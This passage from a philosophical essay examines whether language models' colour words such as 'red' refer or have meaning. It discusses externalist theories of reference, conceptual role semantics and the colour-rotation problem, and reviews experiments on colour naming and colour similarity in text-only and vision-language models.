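The story predicted behaviour poorly. Any current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks, although its corpus contains far more about both than two islanders' messages would. But good advice doesn't answer the argument. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, reads Bender and Koller as holding that even an octopus that perfectly mastered how islanders use "coconut" would not know what the word means, because it could not connect the word to coconuts. The argument therefore depends on the third step. Some philosophers avoid that step by holding that meaning comes from a word's role among other words, but most defenders of the models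 argue that it is wrong about reference.

### Luke, Twin Earth and a man in a tank

The third step fits an older theory of names, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that this theory gives the wrong result when speakers are ignorant or mistaken. Suppose Luke learned the name "Peano" from a single false sentence, the one he later sent. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If the description settled the reference, Luke's message would be about Gödel and true. But the message is false, so "Peano" must refer to Peano even when Luke uses it.

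In Kripke's alternative, someone first fixes the reference of a name, for instance by pointing at a baby. Other people then pick the name up from one another, and a chain of use leads back from each speaker to the person who was named. A speaker at the end of the chain may know almost nothing about that person.

Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. He imagined a Twin Earth like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Putnam also observed that he could talk about elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, because he relied on experts who could. Similarly, most of us can talk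 about vermilion, and be wrong about which things are vermilion, without being able to tell it from scarlet.

These views are forms of externalism, which holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to language models. The symbols in a corpus have a history. The people who wrote "Peano" were on a chain leading back to Peano, and many of those who wrote "red" were looking at red things. A model does not need access to this history for its words to refer, since Luke's words refer even though he has false beliefs about their history. The important question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words. Mandelkern and Linzen think its fluent conversation is some reason to think it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

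They end with an imaginary language user who has no senses. Izzy has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano, which is a good reason to think that reference doesn't require perception. But Izzy has a human mind, and presumably wants to get out. Someone who thinks that reference requires wanting or intending something can therefore accept that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model does.

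### Why "red" and not "coloured"?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history is not enough to give it a referent. He starts from the idea that explaining something means saying why it happened rather than something else. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. John's untreated syphilis may explain why he developed paresis and José didn't if José never had syphilis, but not if José had untreated syphilis too.

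The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because there has never been any XYZ on Earth. But it does not explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen has also been present whenever people have used the word for H₂O. Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists, who do not call pure oxygen "water", would not be enough to explain this. Chemists also use the word for drinking water, which is impure, and what counts as water in a laboratory depends on the experiment. To defer to the right uses, speakers would need the kind of beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was meant to make unnecessary.

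"Red" has the same problem. Everything red is also coloured, so the history of the word leads back to coloured things as surely as to red ones. "In the red" is an even clearer example. The phrase comes from the red ink that bookkeepers used for losses, but it means being in debt, and a theatre can be in the red today without anything red in its accounts.

Sighted English speakers call red apples red and refuse to call green ones red, although both are coloured. This practice could settle what the ordinary colour word "red" refers to where history alone doesn't. A model would not need to share the practice if it could borrow the word from people who do, as Luke borrows "Peano". The oxygen problem therefore shows that history can't be the whole source of reference, but it doesn't rule out a model inheriting reference from its corpus.

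Ostertag's other objection concerns inheritance. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you have not joined the chain that leads to the emperor. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he has doubts about both. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that meaning requires intentions that models can't plausibly have and that deference can't replace those intentions, although people can still acquire true beliefs from what models print.

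### Borrowing a word without intending to

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we should not require more of models than of children, who refer to things without thinking about their speech community. They say reference requires at most an implicit intention to use words as everyone else does, and it is an open question whether a model can have one.

Koch argues that a model's words can refer even if, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the model has no mental states and so no intentions. He thinks Kripke's condition was meant to ensure continuity between other people's use of a name and one's own. People usually achieve this by intending to conform when they first learn the name. Afterwards they can use it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it for something else. A model therefore needs a substitute for intention only while it is learning, and its design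 provides one, because developers build models to use words as the training texts do. This rules out cases like the aardvark. Koch accepts that someone could build a system to depart from its corpus, and his argument wouldn't apply to it.

Green objects to Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Someone who calls a beach ball red may be describing a ball in front of them, which a text-only model can't do. People also use words to apologise and give warnings, and Koch does not assume that models can do either. These differences are real, but Koch's argument only requires that the model's words refer to the same things as the words in its training texts. A blind person can't describe a beach ball by looking at it either, but their word "red" still refers to the colour.

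Green's own account uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's term "phatic act" for producing words as words of a particular language, in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs, and he would have said, without knowing it, that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words. Models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings. His argument covers every word a model can use, including "not" and "red", whereas Koch's covers only names and certain general terms.

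Sensitivity to grammar can't be sufficient. A code could look like Swahili and have the same grammar, but with the words for "dog" and "cat" swapped, so grammar can't explain why "mbwa" refers to dogs when Green says it. It must refer to dogs because he got the word from Swahili speakers. Green's account therefore also needs a link to a community, and we are back to asking what kind of link is enough.

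*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that training does not provide the kind of link Koch wants, because a model treats its corpus only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what the books mean. On this view, a model's words refer because its designers meant it to produce true answers, so an identical model that came into existence by accident would not refer to anything. The model itself needs no intentions, just as a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can state a truth without intending anything.

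The comparison with thermostats is helpful, but the argument against Koch is weaker. It relies partly on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which probably repeats what people have published about language models. Also, processing text as statistical data doesn't rule out picking up words from other users. A child's brain processes speech as patterns of sound, and children still learn names from their parents.

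The least demanding account of reference comes from the philosopher Jessica Pepp. As Millière and Buckner explain, she argues that people sometimes refer involuntarily, and that children refer competently without the intentions Kripke described. She concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass reference on. We can then treat the word "red" from a parrot that learned it from its owner like the word on a shop sign, which refers even though the sign itself doesn't. This is hard to accept only if we assume that the parrot must be referring to something too. If Pepp is right, a model's "red" refers to red in most ordinary sentences, whether or not the model itself refers to anything.

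### A library that coins words

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries, whose output gets its meaning from the human text they were trained on. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, although the photocopier means nothing by it. A model's output is rarely a copy, but the human text still shapes it. Mandelkern and Linzen report that on this view, models' words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible, even though the models don't belong to our speech community.

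The main problem for the view is that models can introduce new names. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up a name for one part of it. Nobody has used the name for that part before, so the model has no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the best way to explain its behaviour. On this view, a model that names part of its drawing and keeps using the name consistently could have the intention that naming requires. Pepp suggests that the model may need only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which doesn't depend on language.

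On both answers, the model is more like a librarian than a library. If a model can intend to name part of a drawing, it can presumably intend to use "red" as people do, so Kripke's condition is no longer an obstacle.

New colour words are an easier case. Suppose you ask a model to name a red that is slightly browner than brick, and it proposes "kilnmark". Your description already identifies the shade in words with inherited meanings, so the model doesn't have to. If you adopt the word, your decision to use it for that shade gives it a referent. The model's intentions matter only if it introduces the word without anyone's help, for example in a story that nobody has read yet.

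### Is "red" enough like "water"?

Kripke and Putnam's best-known arguments are about names and natural kinds. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) object that defenders of the models generalize from these to words in general. They ask what object or event the history of "democracy" could lead back to, and what place "here" could refer to when a model prints it. They also say that adjectives are hard to treat this way. Suppose John and James are hunting each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences describe a single event, that event would have to be both skilful and unskilful. They conclude that such words reflect how people think about events, rather than features events have independently of us.

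Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds. They hold that only people refer, using concepts and intentions that models lack, and that words never refer by themselves. They still want to be able to call a model's statements true or false, so they suggest that its text can be *about* electrons, for example, even though neither the model nor its words can refer to them. On this view, "Ripe tomatoes are red" would be about the colour of tomatoes when a model prints it, and we could check whether it is true in the usual way, so for most practical purposes aboutness would serve as well as reference.

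One of their arguments is less persuasive. They think it obviously would not matter philosophically if a model learned fluent English from ant trails that happened to spell out sentences. But an externalist would agree, because nobody used those trails to talk about anything, so the example suggests that history does matter.

Koch has a reply to the charge that externalism covers too few words. Following the philosophers Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, he extends it to "paradigm terms", which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples. Something is water if it is the same liquid as the samples in our rivers. His other examples include "money" and "point guard", so the kinds don't have to be natural ones, but they must be reasonably objective. Koch doesn't discuss colours, but we could try

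x is red if x is the same colour as most of these samples: ripe tomatoes, blood, fire engines

This solves part of the problem with "coloured", because grass is coloured but isn't the same colour as the samples. But "same colour" is less clear than "same liquid". Two samples of water share a chemical composition whether or not anyone knows about it, but surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look the same red to people. Red things are alike partly in their effect on human eyes and brains, so "same colour" in the definition has to mean "the same colour to people with normal vision".

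The samples also don't determine how similar a colour must be to count as the same. No expert can settle whether a brick is red the way a chemist can settle what a liquid is. The boundary of "red" is a matter of degree, and no hidden fact makes it sharper. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) uses a model of human colour naming that allows for these degrees. The model is based on a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 overlapping categories, so one colour can belong partly to red, dark red, grey and black.

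This doesn't stop the word from referring. People talk about red things even though their own word is vague, and a model that inherits the word inherits its vagueness. The chemists' usage shows that even "water" is less exact than Putnam's story suggests. The externalist argument therefore seems to carry over to "red", except that the judgments of sighted people, rather than the chemical make-up of samples, must settle what the word applies to, and those judgments sometimes leave the answer open.

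The different uses of "red" cause more trouble. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, notes that words with several related senses, such as "book" and "London", are prominent in Noam Chomsky's criticism of externalism. If "red" refers to one colour in "red wine" and another in "red hair", it is unclear what a model's "red" inherits. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "kiwi", which can mean a fruit or a bird. They point to a 2019 study of BERT, in which the hidden states for an ambiguous word fell into separate groups for its different senses. Together with the surrounding words, these groups could help us identify the sense without appealing to the model's intentions. This should work well for distinguishing "red" in "a red dress" from "red" in "a theatre in the red". "Red wine" and "red hair" are harder because the meaning of "red" shifts gradually between them, but this is equally true when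 a person is speaking.

### What photographs add

A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, connects "red" to image data as well as to words. Its image encoder divides a picture into small squares. One version of CLIP, for example, divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The encoder converts each square into a list of numbers and uses attention to mix information between the squares. In a common design, a small network then converts these lists into the format of token embeddings, which the language model processes along with the text.

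Suppose the training data includes a photograph with the caption "a red beach ball". The loss at "red" depends on what the model does with the pixels, so training strengthens the connections through which red pixels make the word more likely. Because the data also contains blue balls and red buses, the model can learn to apply "red" by colour rather than shape. It then has something like the practice by which sighted speakers distinguish "red" from "coloured".

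*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested how well this works in six open models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. The models were asked to name each colour in a standard set of 330 chips with one word. The table shows how often they gave the expected name. The expected names came from people's answers for the 111 most typical chips, and from the predictions of two mathematical models of human colour naming for the full set.

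| Model | 111 typical chips | All 330 chips, first standard | All 330 chips, second standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| Molmo 7B | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| JanusPro 7B | 98% | 81% | 81% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 94% | 74% | 70% |
| MiniCPM V4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 65% | 65% |

The models did well on the chips people agree on most and worse on the others. Some of the apparent errors on the full set may not be real, because the standards are only estimates and many of the extra chips lie near color boundaries. The models are also small, so the figures probably understate what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

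In a second test, the models could use any names for 957 colours. Two of them, GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, took more than 88% of their answers from a shared list of 21 names, while Qwen 2.5 and JanusPro used other terms about half the time, mostly basic names with words like "light" or "dark" added. The names also changed when the same colours appeared on different objects. Colour vocabulary differed even between versions of one model that differed only in the size of the language part. The name a model gives to a colour therefore depends on what it has learned about words as well as on the pixels.

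Igali and Shamoi examined eleven image encoders without asking them to name anything. They showed each encoder the 330 chips as shaded balls and tested how closely the similarities between its internal states for different colours matched the similarities in those colours' degrees of membership in the 86 human categories. The two encoders that matched best, with correlations of about 0.67, had been trained only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without any text. The other nine, including five trained on pictures with captions, scored between 0.44 and 0.58. The gap remained after they controlled for distances between the colours in CIELAB.

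An encoder can therefore organise colours in a fairly human way without ever having encountered the word "red". Captions seem to help instead with connecting colours to objects, which a model needs to do to use "red" correctly in "a red ball". In natural photographs, a probe could read the main object's colour from the caption-trained encoders 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's colour. For the two encoders trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, without text or labels, the difference was 2 points or less. But the encoders also differed in their data and design, so we can't be sure the captions were responsible.

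Whether images settle the question of reference depends on why one doubted it. Someone who thinks that reference requires perception should be largely satisfied. The numbers that make up a photograph depend on the light that came from the ball, without any writer having chosen a word for it. This is the kind of connection to the world that the third step of the sceptical argument demanded, although a sceptic could object that a photograph is just another list of numbers that developers have given to the model. For an externalist, the word "red" could already refer when a text-only model printed it, and images only make the model better at applying it. For someone who thinks that reference requires intentions, images make no difference, because a camera that labelled every picture "red" or "not red" would respond to the colour without intending anything.

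### Could a hidden state be about colour?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Millière and Buckner note that a text-only model arguably meets the first condition indirectly. Tomatoes, for example, affect what people write about them, and this writing affects the model.

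The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects states that help predict tokens. A state that makes "red" more likely after "The tomatoes had ripened to a deep" seems to have the function of tracking a word. The philosopher Patrick Butlin raised this kind of doubt in 2021. If he is right, even a perfect colour circle in a text-only base model's hidden states would represent only how people use colour words.

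Mollo and Millière reply that later training can supply the missing function, especially when it uses human preferences. Suppose a user asks how to tell when strawberries are ripe. A rater prefers the answer that says to wait until they are red all over, because that is how strawberries ripen. Training then strengthens whatever states led to the better answer. On this view, training selects those states because they helped the model be right about strawberries, not just because they matched the corpus.

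There are two difficulties with this for "red". First, raters usually judge the text without a strawberry in front of them, so they reward text that matches their beliefs, and training would reinforce any mistake they shared. This may not be decisive, since a rater's beliefs about strawberries usually come from strawberries in the end. Second, and more seriously, most of the skill with "red" probably comes from pretraining, so later training may hardly affect the states that carry information about colour. A trait can gain a new function if selection keeps it for a new reason, as feathers that first kept animals warm were later kept for flight. But one would need evidence that a model's colour states had gained a new function in this way.

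Researchers could investigate this by training a base model on text in which ripe strawberries are always blue, then rewarding it for true answers about other fruit and, eventually, strawberries. If the hidden states for the strawberries' colour changed along with the answers, and other answers that depend on those states improved too, this would suggest that training was selecting the states for accuracy about colour. If the model learned only to say "red" when asked about strawberries, this would suggest that the states still served only to predict text.

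The case is stronger for vision-language models. When developers score a model on whether it correctly names the colour of a ball in a photograph, the score depends on the ball's colour. If training strengthens an internal state because it helps with this task, there is good reason to say that the state's function is to track colour. The state then misrepresents the ball if it indicates red when the ball is orange.

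## Whether relations among words can fix a meaning

People understand the word "justice", although nobody can point to justice. Because of examples like this, some philosophers and psychologists think that a word gets most of its meaning from its connections with other words and thoughts, rather than from what it refers to, and that a text-only model might be able to learn these connections.

### Meaning as a role

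Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. Ned Block, one of its main defenders, describes it in *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998) as the view that the meaning of a representation is its role in the cognitive life of whoever has it, for instance in perception, thought and decision-making. This fits some words very well. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "acceleration" together, by solving problems with them, rather than learning "force" from a definition that avoids the other two. Similarly, someone who infers "p and q" from its two halves, and either half from "p and q", seems to know what "and" means.

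A role in this sense leaves out many of a word's causes and effects. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares it to the culinary role of herring, which covers whatever affects human dining or results from it but not the amusement that herring may give to penguins. The conceptual role of "red" covers its part in reasoning and decisions, and would include at least these connections:

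- If something is red all over, it is not green all over.
- Anything scarlet is red and anything red is coloured, but not the other way round.
- Red is more like orange than like blue.
- Red can be a sign that a strawberry is ripe, that a piece of iron is hot or that a situation is dangerous.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models have probably learned important parts of such roles. They think the octopus story relies on the assumption that reference determines meaning, and they reject that assumption. "Perpetual motion machine" can't refer to anything, but we understand it well enough to explain why nobody can build one. San Francisco has no king, but people can still reason that a king would live in the Presidio, a park in the city.

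They think that even words for ordinary objects depend less on their referents than one might expect. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These would all be stamps because, roughly, someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" is connected to "payment".

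"Red" is a less favourable example than "stamp", because a red thing has to look a certain way, while a stamp can look like anything as long as it does its job. If strawberries began to turn blue as they ripened and every warning sign became blue, we would not say that blue had become red. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others.

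Piantadosi and Hill also claim that we can't tell what meanings a model has from its design, training data or training objective. If meaning consists in relations among internal states, we have to look at those relations. By this standard, we don't yet know whether text-trained models have the meanings of colour words. Piantadosi and Hill say that Abdou and colleagues recovered the key geometry of colour space from such models, but that study found only a weak match and didn't test whether the models use that geometry.

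Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could supply the roles because people's conceptual roles produced the text. Astronomers can likewise work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produces those movements. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that physicists can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a series of measurements of just one. The analogy is good, but they don't discuss the limitation that such a reconstruction recovers the system's shape and doesn't identify which physical quantity each coordinate stands for.

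### Turning the colour circle

Colour words have the same limitation. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relations lets you determine what a word refers to, but relations fix a structure only up to a mapping that preserves them. If d(x, y) is the distance between two colours, a mapping f preserves the structure when

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours x and y

Take the six evenly spaced colours from the earlier example. Someone who knows only how far apart the words are could assign them to colours in any of these ways, among others:

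| Word | Usual assignment | After half a turn | After a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | red | green | red |
| "orange" | orange | blue | purple |
| "yellow" | yellow | purple | blue |
| "green" | green | red | green |
| "blue" | blue | orange | yellow |
| "purple" | purple | yellow | orange |

Rotating the colour hexagon by half a turn keeps every statement about distance true. "Orange is next to red and yellow" becomes "blue is next to green and purple", which is also true. "Red is further from green than from orange" stays true too. The hexagon has twelve such mappings, six rotations and six reflections, so "red" could stand for any of the six colours and these relations would still hold.

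Exclusion and implication don't distinguish "red" from "green", because nothing is both red and green all over, and things of either colour are coloured. Block noticed a similar problem with "cat" and "dog". If we count only the inferences that seem to hold by definition, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", the two words have the same role. We could add that a cat is not a dog, but that distinguishes the words only for someone who already has both. It doesn't tell us which of another person's words means "cat".

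Outside information about two of the words can be enough to fix the meanings of the rest. If we know that "red" stands for red, only two mappings remain, the usual one and the reflection in the table. If we also know that "orange" stands for orange, only the usual one remains. Learning that "green" stands for green instead wouldn't help, because the reflection also maps "green" to green.

### Yellow, pink and blood

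Real colours are less symmetrical than a hexagon. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid reds and blues, so if text describes yellow as the lightest hue, the word "yellow" must be matched to yellow. One incorrect mapping still fits, a reflection that swaps red with blue and orange with green. Vocabulary can rule it out, because English has a basic word for pale red, "pink", but none for pale blue. Russian has basic words for both, so this clue would fail there.

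The clue about yellow works only if we know what "light" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a mapping, from the psychologist Stephen Palmer, that swaps both blue with yellow and black with white. "Yellow" would then stand for blue and "light" for dark, so "yellow is a light hue" would mean that blue is a dark hue, which is true. Other asymmetries count against this mapping. For example, dark yellow looks brown, while dark blue still looks blue.

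Text also includes sentences such as "blood is red" and "grass is green". If "blood" and "grass" refer to blood and grass, these sentences settle which colours "red" and "green" name. But red and green are opposites in the six-colour example, so we would still need a lemon or a clear sky to tell yellow from blue. Someone who has only text must also identify what "blood" means through its relations to words such as "heart", "wound" and "animal", which raise the same question. With so many relations, it is very unlikely that any rearrangement of the whole vocabulary would keep them all true. The hope is that a large enough network of relations allows only one assignment of meanings to words.

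Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested whether similarities alone can identify colours. They used ratings of how different 93 colours look, taken two at a time, from 426 people with normal colour vision. They collected ratings for the same pairs from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, giving the colours as web colour codes. A program then matched the people's colours with a model's without knowing which was which. It looked for the smallest value of

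mismatch = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference people see between colours i and j, D′ₖₗ is the model's rating of the difference between colours k and l, and Γᵢₖ is the strength of the proposed match between i and k. A rotated match would have a high mismatch unless the similarities were nearly symmetrical. The researchers ran the search 500 times and kept the match with the lowest mismatch.

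| Compared with people with normal colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Distances in CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Distances between the colour codes | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random guessing would match 1.1% of the colours correctly. The result for GPT-4 shows that human colour similarities are irregular enough to identify almost every colour without labels. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, did much worse, but it mostly confused similar colours, so its overall alignment was roughly in the correct orientation. CIELAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate, so a good correlation doesn't guarantee that the relations are precise enough to match individual colours.

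GPT-4 could have compared the numbers in the codes, as in the earlier test of its colour ratings. But simple distances between the codes matched people's colours badly, so it must have done something more. It had probably also learned from images. The experiment therefore shows that colour relations can break the symmetry, but not that text alone supplies relations precise enough to do so.

### Pebbles and inverted colours

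Asymmetries can't solve a deeper problem. Suppose we number 93 pebbles and stipulate that any two are "as different" as GPT-4 rated the corresponding colours. Kawakita and colleagues' program would match 91.4% of the pebbles with people's colours, even though the pebbles have nothing to do with colour.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that, given enough objects, one can always define relations among them with any structure one likes. So if we say only that some things stand in relations with the structure of colour, we say little more than that there are enough things. This is true even if the structure is irregular, because we can define relations with that structure among enough pebbles too. The relations have to be the right ones, so "closer" must mean closer in colour. Adding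 more relations among words won't ensure this if we can reinterpret those relations as well.

A common reply, associated with the philosopher David Lewis, is that some relations are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what our words mean. Similarity in colour affects which fruit people pick and which wires they confuse, whereas our stipulated "difference" between pebbles affects nothing. This reply is plausible, but it relies on what the relations are like in the world as well as on how the words relate to each other.

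Relations among words narrow down what "red" could refer to but can't settle it by themselves. The word's history connects it to the world but, as in the oxygen problem, doesn't distinguish "red" from "coloured". Relations can help to distinguish them, since all red things are coloured but some coloured things are green. For a model that inherits its words from people, history and relations together might settle what "red" refers to, though neither can alone.

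The inverted spectrum raises a different question, which is whether relations can fix how a colour looks to someone. Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Neither would notice, because both would have learned to call violets blue. In the modern version, one person's colour experiences are rotated half a turn around the colour wheel, so that red and green are swapped, as are blue and yellow. That person and everyone else still use "red" for the same colour, and they all correctly call ripe tomatoes red, but the tomatoes look different to that person. If this is possible, even a complete conceptual role, including perception and action, leaves open what it is like to see red.

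The same asymmetries make such an inversion hard to hide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with swapped colours would say that the most vivid blues are lighter than the most vivid yellows. People can also tell apart more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so the person would fail to distinguish some colours that other people can tell apart. *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (Sundström 2002) traces the general form of this argument. Inversion requires experiences with different qualities but the same structure, and the asymmetries seem to rule that out.

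Block answers that there could be creatures, perhaps genetically engineered people, whose colour experience has no such irregularities. If their colours could be inverted without anyone noticing, role doesn't determine experience, even if human colours can't be inverted. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible space of experienced qualities must be asymmetrical. Similarity ratings won't settle this. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, criticise a study that used such ratings to conclude that children and adults have similarly structured colour experience, and say it is unclear what, if anything, the ratings reveal about experience. It is just as unclear what, if anything, GPT-4's ratings reveal about it.

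### Learning colours from examples

The rotation problem also suggests an experiment. If a model already has the right relations among colour words, it should be able to work out what the others stand for once it is told what a few of them stand for. It should also manage this when the whole arrangement has been rotated. Similarly, a lost walker who learns which way is north also knows which way is south, and if told that east is north, would take west to be south.

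Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether GPT-3 and four GPT-2 models, all trained only on text, could name a colour from three numbers giving its amounts of red, green and blue light. They used 367 named colours. Each prompt listed some colours with their numbers and names, such as (255, 0, 0) and "red", and ended with the numbers for a new colour, which the model had to name. They did not change the models' weights.

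The prompts contained 63 or 70 examples, though Piantadosi and Hill describe them as "a few examples". In the harder test, the examples were the three primary and three secondary colours plus 57 colours from one region of colour space, such as the region around red. The model then had to name colours outside that region, such as navy blue. In the easier test, the researchers added 64 randomly chosen colours to the same six.

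They ran each test in three "worlds". The first used the true numbers. In the second, they rotated the colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "red" had the numbers of another colour but kept its distances from the other names. In the third, they assigned names to numbers at random, which destroyed the relations. An answer counted as correct if it was the right name or part of it, so "green" was accepted for "dark green". The table gives GPT-3's accuracy. The last row uses a stricter score for the harder test.

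| Test | True numbers | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 42% | 41% | 14% |
| Harder test | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Harder test, whole name required | 19% | 20% | 8% |

The paper's tables give an accuracy of over 40% for the easier test, although its discussion attributes that figure to the harder one. No GPT-2 model got more than 11% on the harder test. GPT-3's mistakes were often sensible, as when it called dark red "wine". On average, the colour it named was 96 units from the right one, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

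Patel and Pavlick conclude that GPT-3 succeeded by using relations among words instead of memorised lists of codes, because rotation hardly affected its accuracy. Rotation rules out remembered codes, but it leaves open another explanation. A program with no information about colour words could find the example with the closest numbers and copy part of its name. If "light blue" was in the prompt, it could answer "blue" for dark blue and get full marks. Rotation preserves the distances between the numbers, so the program would do as well in the rotated world as in the original and badly in the random one, as GPT-3 did.

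The stricter score should exclude most of this copying, since the right name was not in the prompt. But in the random world, a model can only guess which of the 304 missing names belongs to a colour, so it should be right about 0.3% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 8% of the time. Perhaps some of the test colours were also in the prompts, or the scoring was looser than the paper describes. The gap between 8% and 20% still suggests that GPT-3 used some knowledge of how colour names are related, but the unexplained 8% makes the result less secure.

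If we accept the result, it illustrates both the rotation problem and a partial solution. The examples determined where GPT-3 placed "red", and they could lead it to a false position about as easily as to the true one. Rotation can make yellow darker than blue, so the asymmetries evidently did little to keep the words in place. Without any examples, GPT-3 gave the right name for only 7.3% of the codes. If two rigid three-dimensional spaces matched perfectly, four examples not all in one plane would be enough to align them. GPT-3 failed with five and kept improving until it had about 60, which suggests that its arrangement of the names fitted the numbers only roughly.

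A sceptic could also object that the numbers are just more symbols, like the Hungarian words in a Hungarian dictionary. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that they could test only things that text can represent, and that numbers would be a poor substitute for more complex images. Later experiments have used pictures, and some have used no examples at all. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews several, including a model of early word learning in which a learner has a few links between words and images and finds more by matching the relations among the words with those among the images. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match image models with language models without any such links, and succeeded in many cases.

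*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) did this with seven vision models and three language models. Without training on any pairs of pictures and words, its method sorted small photographs into ten categories with an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. It was much less precise at matching pictures with their captions. On average, about 15% of the wrong candidates ranked above the right one, compared with 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. The error rose to about 24% when the pictures and the text came from different collections. These tests used whole scenes, so they don't measure how well the method would work for colour words. They show that the relations a model learns from text are similar enough to those in pictures to identify some things without paired examples, although a researcher still has to supply the pictures.

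### If every connection counts

Even if relations can fix a meaning, it isn't clear which relations count. Someone who learns that astronomers' "red dwarfs" often look orange has a new belief about the word "red". If every connection is part of the word's role, its meaning has changed a little, and so have the meanings of "orange", "star" and every word connected to those. Philosophers call this view holism. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that, if it were true, no two people could mean the same thing by a word, because no two people share all their beliefs.

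One response is to count only some of the connections, such as the one from "red" to "coloured" but not the one about stars, though it is hard to say where to draw the line. Block prefers to treat meanings as more or less similar, rather than simply the same or different. An astronomer and a child would then mean nearly the same thing by "red", which is probably enough to explain how they understand each other.

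Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models provide a way to measure similarity of meaning. Two models may have embeddings of different lengths, so we can't compare the numbers for "red" directly, but we can compare the words closest to "red" in each model. The more of these neighbours the models share, the more similar the meaning of "red" is in both. This works well for two models of English, because neighbours such as "crimson" are spelled the same in both. To compare English "red" with Hungarian "piros", we would already need to know which neighbours correspond, because their spellings differ.

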